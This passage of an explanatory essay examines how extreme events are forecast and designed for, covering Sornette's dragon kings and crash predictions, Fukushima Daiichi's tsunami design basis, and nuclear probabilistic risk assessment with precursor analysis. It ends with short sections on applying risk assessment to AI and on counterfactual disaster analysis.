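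COVID-19 is a weaker candidate for a black swan. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and a related coronavirus spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. In 2018 the World Health Organization put "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious epidemic, on its list of research priorities. The timing and the particular virus were a surprise, but people who worked in public health already knew that a pandemic was possible. Taleb himself rejected the black swan label for COVID-19 in 2020.

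The pandemic also casts doubt on one of Taleb's claims about black swans. He writes that the 9/11 attacks would not have happened if the risk had been reasonably conceivable the day before, because someone would have locked the cockpit doors. Governments had considered the risk of a pandemic for decades, but many were still badly prepared when one came.

### Sornette's dragon kings

If 9/11 does not lie on the curve that fits the smaller attacks, it may have had a different kind of cause. Sornette calls such an event a dragon king. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, define these as extreme events that belong to a different population from the rest because they were amplified by a mechanism that was not fully at work in the others. The "king" comes from countries where the monarch is far richer than you would expect from the distribution of everyone else's wealth.

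The distinction matters for prediction. On the power-law view, a great earthquake is a small earthquake that happened not to stop, so nothing distinguishes it when it begins. If the largest events have their own mechanism, that mechanism may leave traces as it builds up. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, present this idea as a direct rebuttal of the black swan. However, they treat a black swan as any large event in the tail of a power law, which is not Taleb's definition.

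Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment on rats that Sornette describes, using a seizure-causing drug that makes neurons excite one another more strongly. In nine rats on a low dose, the energy of the seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest dose they could tolerate, the smaller seizures still followed one, but there was also an excess of very large seizures. This is much stronger evidence than an odd point at the end of a curve, because the researchers changed the proposed mechanism and saw the excess appear.

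The evidence from earthquakes is disputed. Some faults seem to produce more very large earthquakes than their smaller ones would suggest, but some seismologists have found that this excess disappears when they do not divide the region by fault. Sornette acknowledges that the excess may be a statistical artefact.

Sornette's main example is the stock market. The Nasdaq index falls by 10 per cent in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and should happen about once in four million years. Crashes this large have happened several times in recent decades, so the days cannot be independent. Sornette and his colleague Anders Johansen therefore measured drawdowns, meaning the whole loss from a peak to the next low. One curve fitted about 99 per cent of them, but a statistical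 test rejected the hypothesis that the largest few came from the same distribution. About two thirds of these outliers were crashes that followed a bubble.

In Sornette's account, a bubble grows because investors copy one another. Rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further, so growth speeds up until the market becomes unstable. After that, almost any bad news can set off a fall. He compares the market to a ruler balanced upright on a finger, where the instability matters more than the puff of air that tips it over.

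The model predicts a particular pattern in prices, the log-periodic power law. In its usual form, the price p at time t follows

ln p(t) = A + B(c − t)^k + C(c − t)^k cos(ω ln(c − t) − φ)

where c is the critical date at which the bubble is most likely to end. The first two terms describe growth that gets faster as c approaches. The cosine adds oscillations that also speed up. If one peak comes 16 months before the critical date and the next comes 8 months before it, the following peaks should come at 4 months, 2 months and 1 month. Fitting the formula to past prices gives an estimate of c.

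Sornette has used a similar formula for the pressure tanks of rockets. Engineers raise the load on a tank and record the sound of its fibres cracking. The pattern of cracking indicates when the tank will burst. He reports that the European aerospace industry uses the method routinely. Manufacturers can test many similar tanks and see when each one fails, but there are few large market crashes to learn from.

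### The record of the crash forecasts

Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, writes that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 all showed distinct patterns beforehand, and that his group successfully gave warning before American house prices peaked in 2006 and before major falls in Chinese shares. He and Wei-Xing Zhou gave the warning about house prices in a paper posted in June 2005. His earlier paper lists other successes, including a prediction he and Johansen made in January 1999 that Japan's Nikkei index would rise by 50 per cent that year. Most forecasters expected it to fall, and it rose by just over 49 per cent.

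The formula has seven adjustable numbers, and the analyst also chooses where the data begin. That much freedom lets an analyst find accelerating oscillations in many price series, including some that do not end in a crash. In 2001 the economist James Feigenbaum tested American share prices before the crash of October 1987. The oscillations were not statistically significant once he left out the final year of data, and he was unconvinced by the evidence that a separate mechanism causes the largest drawdowns. Sornette and Johansen replied that the final year contains most of the signal. This is a fair answer to his test, but it does not show how often the same pattern appears when no crash follows. Sornette's group later rewrote the formula to make the fits more stable, and it compares results from many starting dates.

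It is also hard to say when a forecast has failed. Sornette stresses that the method predicts the end of a bubble, which may be a crash, a plateau or a slow decline. In October 2007 he told a hedge-fund conference that a bubble in Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong would end in early 2008. The index fell by 20 per cent about a month after his talk, and he counts the forecast as a success. Investors who heeded the warning would have done well, but any who trusted the date and held their shares until early 2008 would have sold too late to avoid that first fall.

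The group has also made clear mistakes. In 2002 Sornette and Zhou forecast a severe further decline in American shares lasting into 2004, but prices rose strongly from the spring of 2003. A list of successes is not enough to judge the method, because it leaves out the false alarms. Suppose a group follows 100 markets and ten of them crash. If it gives warnings for eight of those ten and for 18 of the other 90, it has caught most of the crashes, but more than two thirds of its warnings were false alarms.

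Sornette's group tried to answer this objection with the Financial Bubble Experiment, which began in 2009. The group wrote down its forecasts, published a digital fingerprint of the documents so that nobody could alter them unnoticed, and released the contents months later. This procedure makes failed forecasts much harder to forget, although someone still has to decide what counts as the end of a bubble. Keeping the forecasts secret also stopped them from influencing the market. In his 2025 essay, Sornette compares prediction to a doctor's diagnosis, which identifies a dangerous condition but not when the illness will strike. Doctors can check a diagnostic test by counting how many healthy people it wrongly identifies as ill, but the essay gives no such figure for markets.

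## Designing for events larger than the historical record

Engineers have to choose a single height for a sea wall, even when the estimates it is based on are uncertain. When they design a dam, a bridge or a nuclear plant, they similarly have to choose a set of events that it must withstand, called the design basis. For floods and earthquakes, the events that matter most are often larger than any on record at the site.

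### Return periods and margins

One way to set a design basis is to choose a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A flood at least as high as the 1,000-year flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. PreventionWeb's *Deterministic and probabilistic risk modelling* (2026), a guide from the UN's disaster risk office, stresses that such floods do not come at regular intervals, and that a recent flood does not make another one soon any less likely.

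Over a plant's 40-year life, the chance of at least one 1,000-year flood is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4 per cent. For 20 plants on separate coasts with independent floods, the chance that at least one plant has such a flood in that time is 55 per cent.

A century of measurements has a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing no 1,000-year flood. By the rule of three, a record needs to cover about 3,000 years to have a 95 per cent chance of containing one. Nuclear engineers usually design for events with a return period of about 10,000 years, which would require a record of about 30,000 years for the same chance. Without such a record, they can extrapolate from smaller events, with all the problems of fitting a tail, or add a margin to the largest known event.

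The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes how designers in the 1960s and 1970s usually added the margin for earthquakes. They took the largest earthquake in the region's records, increased its magnitude, and assumed that it would strike at the closest possible point to the site. They did not calculate a return period. Studies in the 1990s found that the design earthquakes of existing plants had return periods of anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 years. The median was 10,000 years, which is about what engineers now aim for, but some plants had return periods only a tenth as long.

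### Fukushima Daiichi's design tsunami

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi plant on coastal land that was naturally 30 to 35 metres above the sea. It dug away more than 20 metres of soil and rock, putting four reactors at 10 metres, two at 13 metres, and the seawater pumps at 4 metres. Digging down reached firmer rock and made cooling water much cheaper to pump.

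TEPCO designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami 3.122 metres high, the water level at a port 50 kilometres to the south after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. It did not add the customary margin. The earthquake data for the site went back only to 1611 and contained no large earthquake directly offshore in the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, so TEPCO did not assume one there. But an earthquake that happens once every 1,000 years on average has a 67 per cent chance of being absent from a 400-year record.

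In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis by computer simulation. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, obtained a maximum of 5.7 metres and raised its seawater pumps. The simulations varied the position, depth and angle of known earthquakes, but the method used a fixed list of places where earthquakes could start. None of these was in the trench facing Fukushima, so running more simulations would not have revealed the danger.

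In 2002, a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, said an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench. A government disaster council decided not to plan for such an earthquake off Fukushima, because it was unclear whether planners could assume one where none had occurred before.

TEPCO tried out the idea in 2008. The research body had not specified how the sea floor would move, so TEPCO borrowed a model of an 1896 earthquake further north that had caused a 38-metre tsunami. The highest water level in the result was 15.7 metres, at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres. IAEA gives these successive estimates:

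| Year | Tsunami height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Water level after the 1960 Chilean earthquake |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Standard method |
| 2006 | Over 10 m, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | Trial of a probabilistic method |
| 2008 | 8.4–10.2 m in front of the reactors, up to 15.7 m elsewhere | Large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima |
| 2008–2009 | 8.7–9.2 m | Model of the 869 Jogan earthquake |
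| 2009 | 6.1 m | Standard method with better sea-floor and tide data |

The licensed design basis stayed at 3.122 metres throughout. The regulator had not asked for any of these estimates and did not formally review those made with the standard method.

### The Jogan tsunami

The Jogan earthquake of 869 sent a tsunami across the plains north of Fukushima. A large tsunami carries sand inland and leaves a layer that later soil may preserve. Geologists can map how far such layers extend, date them, and work out what kind of earthquake would have flooded that area. By 2008 they had proposed that the source of the Jogan tsunami extended south from the waters off Miyagi, the neighboring prefecture, to those off Fukushima.

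TEPCO's trial calculation with this source produced a wave that would have covered the seawater pumps but not reached the reactor buildings. The company also had five boreholes dug along the coast near Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini. Only the two northernmost contained tsunami deposits. TEPCO concluded that the evidence did not fully match the proposed source and that more research was needed.

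Finding no sand is weaker evidence than finding some. A wave may carry little sand to a particular spot, and erosion or ploughing may remove what it leaves. The deposits therefore show the minimum extent of the flood, and a model fitted to them may underestimate the size of the earthquake. The proposed Jogan earthquake had a magnitude of about 8.4.

### Whether TEPCO should have acted

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* (2011) describes the company's 2008 calculation as based on "hypothetical assumptions", since the standard method didn't include the earthquake it assumed and there was no agreed model for that earthquake. In June 2009 TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and the study was still under way in March 2011.

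Asking for a review was reasonable, but the IAEA criticises TEPCO for taking no precautions while it waited, and the regulator for not requiring any. Temporary precautions could be justified without proof that the research body was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its view had a one in ten chance of being correct, and that such earthquakes, if possible, came once in 1,000 years. The chance of a flood over 20 more years of operation would have been about 0.2 per cent. That would have justified any effective precaution costing less than a 500th of the damage from an accident, and watertight doors for the electrical rooms would probably have cost far less than that.

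The Japanese parliament's inquiry concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and foreseeable. But in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives. Lower courts had found the 2002 warning too unreliable to oblige the executives to shut the plant down.

### The wave of 11 March 2011

The earthquake struck at 14:46 with a magnitude of 9.0. Three of the six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling, which usually requires electricity. The earthquake had cut the power lines to the plant, but the emergency diesel generators started as intended.

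According to the IAEA, the first wave arrived about 40 minutes later and rose 4 to 5 metres. The sea walls, built for 5.5 metres, kept it out. About ten minutes after that, a wave about 13 metres high at the shore went over the walls and flooded the ground around the first four reactors to a height of up to 15.5 metres.

The water wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators, and flooded generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. Two air-cooled generators above the flood seemed undamaged but were useless because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. Of 13 emergency generators, only one, at Unit 6, kept supplying power.

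The plant also had batteries, which should have lasted eight hours. At Units 1, 2 and 4 the flood disabled the battery systems within 10 to 15 minutes, so operators didn't know the water levels or pressures. TEPCO reported that power-supply trucks could do little because there was almost no working switchgear to connect them to. Workers used car batteries to open valves. The fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, and hydrogen exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. Units 5 and 6 survived because workers ran cables from the one working generator to Unit 5.

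The 15.7 metres calculated in 2008 is close to the 15.5 metres reached in 2011 partly by coincidence. The trial calculation assumed a rupture 200 kilometres long and 50 wide, but the real one was about 500 by 200. In front of the reactors, the trial wave was several metres lower than the real one. At Fukushima Daini, only about 10 kilometres away, the wave was about 9 metres. TEPCO later attributed the difference to waves from separate parts of the rupture, which arrived at Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another. Nobody had considered this beforehand. Even so, the trial correctly showed that the sea could reach the main buildings.

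The flood is also strong evidence against the probabilistic trial of 2006. If the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of one within five years would have been 1 in 20,000. It is much more likely that the model was wrong, a danger that Ord and colleagues described for very small calculated risks.

### Onagawa and Tokai

The Onagawa plant, 120 kilometres to the north, was closer to the earthquake and met a wave of 13.8 metres. Its main buildings stood at 14.8 metres and stayed above the water, even though its owner, Tohoku Electric, had begun with a tsunami estimate no higher than TEPCO's. That estimate, made in 1970 from historical records, was only 2 to 3 metres. The company later raised it to 9.1 metres and then to 13.6, still slightly below the actual wave.

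Onagawa survived because its designers had put it far higher than their own estimate required. Japanese accounts give much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company who knew the history of the Jogan tsunami. The designers also had more obvious reasons for caution, since the coast has narrow, V-shaped bays that amplify tsunamis and the region had records of waves as high as 38 metres. A wave one or two metres higher could still have caused a disaster.

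The Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, is a better example of acting on uncertain evidence. The standard method estimated a tsunami height of 4.9 metres, but in 2007 the local government published a scenario that implied 5.7 metres, so the plant's owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps. In 2011 the tsunami reached 5.4 metres, and the plant shut down safely.

### Cliff-edge effects

The shaking at Fukushima Daiichi also exceeded the design basis, but the IAEA found no sign that it had caused notable damage to safety equipment. Japanese rules required reactor buildings to withstand three times the sideways force assumed in designing ordinary buildings, which gave them extra strength. Steel and concrete can also usually bend or crack somewhat before they fail.

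Floodwater that stays just below a doorway does no harm, but slightly higher water can fill the basement. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, in which a small increase beyond some limit causes a sudden, severe failure. Fukushima Daiichi had one cliff edge at 4 metres, where the pumps stood, and another at 10 metres, where water could enter the main buildings. A 9-metre wave would probably have destroyed the pumps but left the air-cooled generators and the batteries working. The actual wave disabled nearly everything at once, including safeguards that designers had counted as separate.

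If a wave slightly higher than the design basis would cause a catastrophe, the design has a cliff edge, and its safety depends on the exact height of a wave that nobody has seen. If there is no cliff edge, the design basis can be somewhat wrong without causing a catastrophe. An engineer therefore needs to know what happens just beyond the design basis as well as how likely the sea is to exceed it.

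### Longer records and a changing climate

Geological evidence can extend a record far beyond written history. To estimate earthquake risk, Japanese regulators once counted a fault as active if it had moved in the past 50,000 years. In 2006 they extended the period to 120,000–130,000 years, and in 2013 to as much as 400,000 where the more recent layers are missing. Each change added faults that earlier assessments had left out.

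Analysts can also look at similar places elsewhere. A century of data from ten trenches gives 1,000 trench-years of evidence, if the trenches are comparable. Earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile in 1960 and 9.2 in Alaska in 1964 had occurred around the Pacific before Fukushima Daiichi received its first permit. The IAEA argues that designers could therefore have assumed a magnitude of 9 or more for the Japan Trench, but most Japanese seismologists thought that trench was different. As with nuclear war, the estimate depended on the choice of reference class.

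Old evidence is a good guide to earthquakes because plates move in much the same way as they did in 869. For storms and floods, a changing climate makes both the old evidence and the return period less reliable. If the yearly chance of a flood stays at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one flood in 50 years is 39 per cent. If the yearly chance rises steadily from 1 to 3 per cent over that time, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent.

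Rising seas can quickly make extreme floods more likely. Suppose that on some coast the 1,000-year flood is half a metre higher than the 100-year flood. If the sea rises by half a metre and nothing else changes, a wall built for the old 1,000-year flood will protect only against the new 100-year flood. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, projected in its 2021 report that by 2100 sea levels that used to occur once a century would occur at least once a year at more than half of the world's tide gauges.

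### Preparing for a loss of power from any cause

An event could exceed any design basis. Critics of ever-larger design events point out that each extra metre of seawall costs money, and a higher wave could still overtop it. One answer is to design the plant to fail gradually, so that people have time to prevent the worst outcomes.

Suppose a plant will melt down if the sea rises above the 1,000-year flood level, which has a 4 per cent chance of happening over 40 years. Raising the sea wall to the 10,000-year level cuts the chance of a meltdown to 0.4 per cent. Backup equipment that prevents a meltdown in nine floods out of ten achieves the same reduction, without anyone needing to know how high the 10,000-year flood is. It may also help after a fire, an earthquake or an attack. However, the nine-out-of-ten figure is hard to estimate because there have been very few real emergencies.

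European regulators combined the two approaches in the stress tests of 2011 and 2012. Operators had to work out how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before conditions at the plant would deteriorate abruptly. They also had to assume that the plant lost its power and cooling, however unlikely that seemed, and show how much time the staff would have to respond.

*Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a similar change in the United States. Regulators had mostly tried to make severe accidents unlikely and had set few direct requirements for coping with one. After Fukushima, they ordered plants to acquire new equipment, including portable pumps and generators. A task force recommended that every plant be able to cope without mains or generator power for at least 8 hours, and for 72 hours with additional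 equipment and procedures. It also recommended storing supplies off-site that could reach a plant even if a disaster had damaged the roads.

The task force also recommended a rule requiring plants to reassess flood and earthquake hazards every ten years. The NRC carried out one round of reassessments but did not adopt the rule. Its staff instead review new hazard information as it appears. Japan's new regulator can now require improvements at existing plants. Onagawa has a sea wall that rises 29 metres above sea level, and one of the plant's reactors restarted in 2024. WENRA, the association of western European regulators, has set a common target that natural events should exceed a plant's design basis no more than once in 10,000 years on average.

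Portable equipment can also fail abruptly when an event slightly exceeds what it is protected against. The American task force's interim proposal was to protect it against events within the design basis, so a larger flood could disable both the plant and its backup. Equipment stored far away avoids this problem, but it takes time to arrive and needs a dry place to connect. At Fukushima Daiichi, workers laid hoses to pump seawater into the reactors, but the explosion at Unit 3 damaged the hoses and fire engines.

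## Estimating risk from component failures and precursors

Backup equipment prevents a meltdown only if it starts when needed. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the rates of ordinary failures, such as generators that do not start, valves that stick and power lines that go down, to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses mains power once every 20 years on average. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If neither starts, there is a one in five chance that the mains will not come back before the fuel overheats. Only one path through this tree ends in core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and begins to melt. Its yearly probability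 is

1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/5 = 1 in 1,000,000

A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes. Analysts could use one to estimate the figure of 1 in 100 for each generator. A flat battery, a blocked fuel line or a broken cooling pump will each stop a generator. If the chances of these are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 per cent, the generator fails about 1 per cent of the time. Analysts add small probabilities where any one cause is enough (an OR gate) and multiply them where several things must fail together (an AND gate).

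Engineers can measure the inputs to this calculation. If 100 such plants test both generators every month, they run 24,000 tests in ten years, with about 240 failures.

### Common-cause failure

Multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 is valid only if the two generators fail independently. Common-cause failures violate that condition. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. Generators may likewise share a mechanic, a fuel delivery or a basement that floods.

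Suppose that one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both generators. The chance of losing both to a shared cause is 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000. The chance of losing them to separate causes is (0.9 × 1/100)², or about 1 in 12,000. The total is about 1 in 925, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the independent calculation. The risk of core damage is therefore about 11 times as high, even though each generator is as reliable as before.

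| Yearly chance of core damage | Independent failures | One failure in ten disables every generator |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 93,000 |
| Three generators | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A third generator cuts the risk by a factor of 100 if the generators fail independently, but by only 7 per cent if shared causes can disable all three. A different kind of backup, such as a steam-driven pump in another building, would help much more because fewer causes could disable it along with the generators.

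The share of failures with a common cause is also hard to measure, because such failures are rare. If that share were one in 100, the risk with two generators would only double.

In the late 1960s, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, called this figure "nonsense". AEC staff put the failure rate of shutdown systems at about 1 in 1,000. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

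### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had wanted a believable accident probability since the 1950s. Its 1957 study of a worst-case accident, WASH-740, estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. The study's probability estimate, about one in a million per reactor-year, came from a poll of experts, some of whom refused to give a number.

A 1965 update, which the AEC did not publish, produced two estimates of how often a major accident would occur. One, based on the short operating record, was at most one in 500 years of operation. The other, based on judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant, was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. Bartel writes that the AEC attributed the large error in these probabilities to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

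In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to try again. By then engineers had fault trees, which Bell Labs had created in 1962 for the American missile programme. Rasmussen's team of nearly 60 people examined two reactors in detail, using event trees to lay out possible accidents and fault trees to estimate the chance of failure at each branch. The team published the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, in 1975.

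Rasmussen had expected to confirm the figure of one in a million. The 1974 draft instead put the chance of an accident at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, though it found that most accidents would do less harm than people had feared. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures.

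### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. The study's executive summary also compared the risk with those of plane crashes and natural disasters. Critics objected that Rasmussen's probabilities, unlike plane crash rates, were not well measured. In 1977 the NRC, which had taken over regulating reactors, appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

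*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed the study's method but criticized its numbers. According to Bartel, the group found that the study handled earthquakes, fires and human error poorly, and considered accidents only at full power. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the study greatly understated their uncertainty, as Lewis explained in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

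The engineering contractor Science Applications, Inc. disagreed about the first point. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that Rasmussen's average was probably 12 times too high, but also concluded that the error bars were 13 times too small.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. On 28 March, pumps that supplied cooling water at Three Mile Island stopped, and the backup pumps failed to deliver any. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed, and cooling water drained out through it. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, the operators switched them off, and part of the core melted.

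The accident combined a small leak with human error, as the study had warned. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, credits the accident with rescuing probabilistic risk assessment, because the official inquiries that followed called for wider use of the method. The accident also supported the Lewis group's point that regulators had been neglecting small leaks and human error.

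Three Mile Island is much weaker evidence about the total risk. The chance of a melt that early was 3 to 4 per cent at Rasmussen's median rate, compared with about 30 per cent at a rate ten times higher. The accident therefore suggests that the median was too low, but one accident cannot show by how much.

### From event report to precursor

The Lewis group also recommended analysing real mishaps with the methods Rasmussen had applied to hypothetical accidents. The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the programme's first study reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, events that formed part of a path to core damage.

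American nuclear plants must by law tell the NRC whenever a safety function fails or the plant departs from the terms of its licence. NRC staff first screen out the reports that are clearly minor. In 2024, screening removed 141 of 165 reports and left 24 events to analyse (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

For a full analysis, the staff enter the event into a computer model of the plant's event trees and fault trees. They assign a probability of 1 to each failure that occurred and leave the other safeguards at their usual failure rates. Even a generator that started during the event keeps its usual failure rate, because it might not have started.

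The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. One applies when equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong, and analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose one generator at the invented plant was out of order for 90 days. During that time, the chance of losing mains power was 1.2 per cent, the chance of the other generator failing was 1 in 100, and the chance of the power staying off too long was 1 in 5. Multiplying these and subtracting the plant's normal risk for 90 days gives an increase of about 2 in 100,000. If the second generator may have the same fault, its chance of failing rises to about 1 in 9, and the increase in risk becomes 26 in 100,000.

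The risk from a failure depends heavily on how long it lasts. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee closed the wrong valve, disabling half of a cooling system while the other half was down for maintenance. An operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event did not count as a precursor.

When an accident sequence has started, such as with a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance that it would have damaged the core. The South Texas 1 reactor lost outside power in July 2024. It shut down and its backup systems started, and analysts estimated the conditional probability of core damage at 4 in a million.

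An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). Some plants have a higher threshold for events that start an accident sequence, to exclude routine shutdowns. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana in March 2024 had a conditional probability of 6 in a million, higher than that of the power loss at South Texas. The fire did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

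The 24 events yielded nine precursors, and an inspection of a failed generator at Waterford added a tenth. Six of the ten involved emergency generators or their supporting equipment. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000. It uses significant precursors in preparing its yearly report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. The NRC found no event at a commercial plant that met the criteria for that report in fiscal year 2025.

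From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Hunter takes the absence of any rising trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight is working. But the number of precursors is a poor measure of risk, because one more event as serious as either of those two would have raised the decade's total risk by about a third while adding only one to the count.

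### Adding precursors together

Adding up the conditional probabilities gives a rough estimate of how many core-damage accidents to expect over a period. Dividing by the number of reactor-years gives the rate per reactor-year. For 1969 to 1979, the NRC's analysts estimated 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 46 times Rasmussen's median. For 1980 and 1981, they estimated 0.16. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) puts the American rate since 1980 at about 0.06. Sattison cautions against reading a trend into the programme's yearly reports, because the screening rules and models changed so often.

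The sum can count the same danger twice. In a hypothetical plant, the only backup generator is out of order 1 per cent of the time, and losing the mains during that time always damages the core. The mains fails once every 20 years. Over 1,000 years there should be 50 mains failures, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening while the generator is out of order, so the expected number of accidents is 0.5.

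A precursor analyst would record the 50 mains failures and add up their probabilities of coinciding with a generator fault, which gives 0.5. The analyst would also record the generator's faults, which last ten years in total. At one mains failure every 20 years, these add another 0.5. The total of 1 is twice the true figure because it counts a mains failure during a generator fault twice, once with the mains failures and once with the generator faults.

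Real accidents can also make the estimate too high. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of one, although the relief valve might have closed and prevented the meltdown. In Wheatley and colleagues' figures for the whole American record, that accident contributes almost as much as all the other precursors combined. The estimate can be too low, however, because the sum leaves out events below the threshold and any that the model cannot represent.

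### Accidents missing from the model

The risk assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland contains more than 200 initiating events, 21,730 basic failures and errors, and over 10,000 pages of documentation. Even a model this large may miss an important path to an accident. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding by the NRC that the NRC's models failed to capture 30 per cent of American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

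Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, told an NRC audience in 2015 that Rasmussen's study had missed no important accident sequences. That is impressive for a first attempt, but identifying a sequence is easier than estimating its probability accurately. The sequences in the study included the loss of all power, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

Designers have since tried to fill the gaps that the Lewis group found. Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, describe an assessment of an entire two-reactor site, covering spent fuel, earthquakes, fires and periods when the reactors are shut down. They caution that they had to simplify some parts and leave others incomplete because time, money and information were limited.

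The world's reactors provide a crude check on the totals. By 2018 they had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the target for new plants, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be 0.15. There were five, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. The three at Fukushima had a common cause, and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design. But even if we leave out Chernobyl and count Fukushima once, two accidents remain, and the chance of two or more at the new-plant rate would have been only 1 per cent. The target for older plants, 1 in 10,000, implies 1.5 accidents and fits the record much better.

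Defenders of the method reply that it is mainly useful for comparing weaknesses, and that the ranking can be right even when the estimate of total risk is wrong. If every failure rate in a model is three times too low, the most dangerous valve may still rank first. Rasmussen's study was useful in this way before Three Mile Island because it raised the ranking of small leaks.

A ranking can still be right when errors affect all parts of the model alike, but it cannot include an accident that the model leaves out. It can also be wrong if the model underestimates common causes of failure. If analysts assume that generators fail independently, a third one looks like an excellent investment for the invented plant, when a different kind of backup would be much better. Precursors help analysts find such mistakes. Sattison points out that the model may be inadequate if analysts cannot place a noteworthy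 event anywhere in it.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to apply the method to general-purpose AI systems. Assessors trace paths to harm in society from a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world. They put the likelihood and severity of each path into broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions, so that others can challenge a particular step instead of arguing about the total. A generator's failure rate comes from thousands of tests on similar machines, but most steps from an AI capability to a catastrophe have no comparable data. The bands therefore depend heavily on judgement, and a new capability can open paths the assessors did not list.

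### Asking how a past event could have gone worse

Most hazards have neither a legal requirement to report mishaps nor a detailed model for analysing them. For these cases, Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, proposes a looser method based on downward counterfactuals, which are versions of past events with worse outcomes. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) tabulates the worse losses that each historical event might have caused and assigns each loss a probability.

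The search works in small steps, and Woo's *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019) compares it to a parlour game. Analysts start with a real event and take turns suggesting a change that would have made the loss somewhat larger, perhaps by 10 per cent. They stop when nobody can think of another plausible change.

The earthquake in Nepal on 25 April 2015 killed about 9,000 people. It also wrecked about 26,000 classrooms, which were empty because it struck on a Saturday. Woo puts the chance of such an earthquake striking during lessons at about 20 per cent, and estimates that the death toll could then have exceeded 25,000. This is a strong example because only the timing has to change, and earthquakes are as likely on one day of the week as another, so the probability can be calculated from the school timetable.

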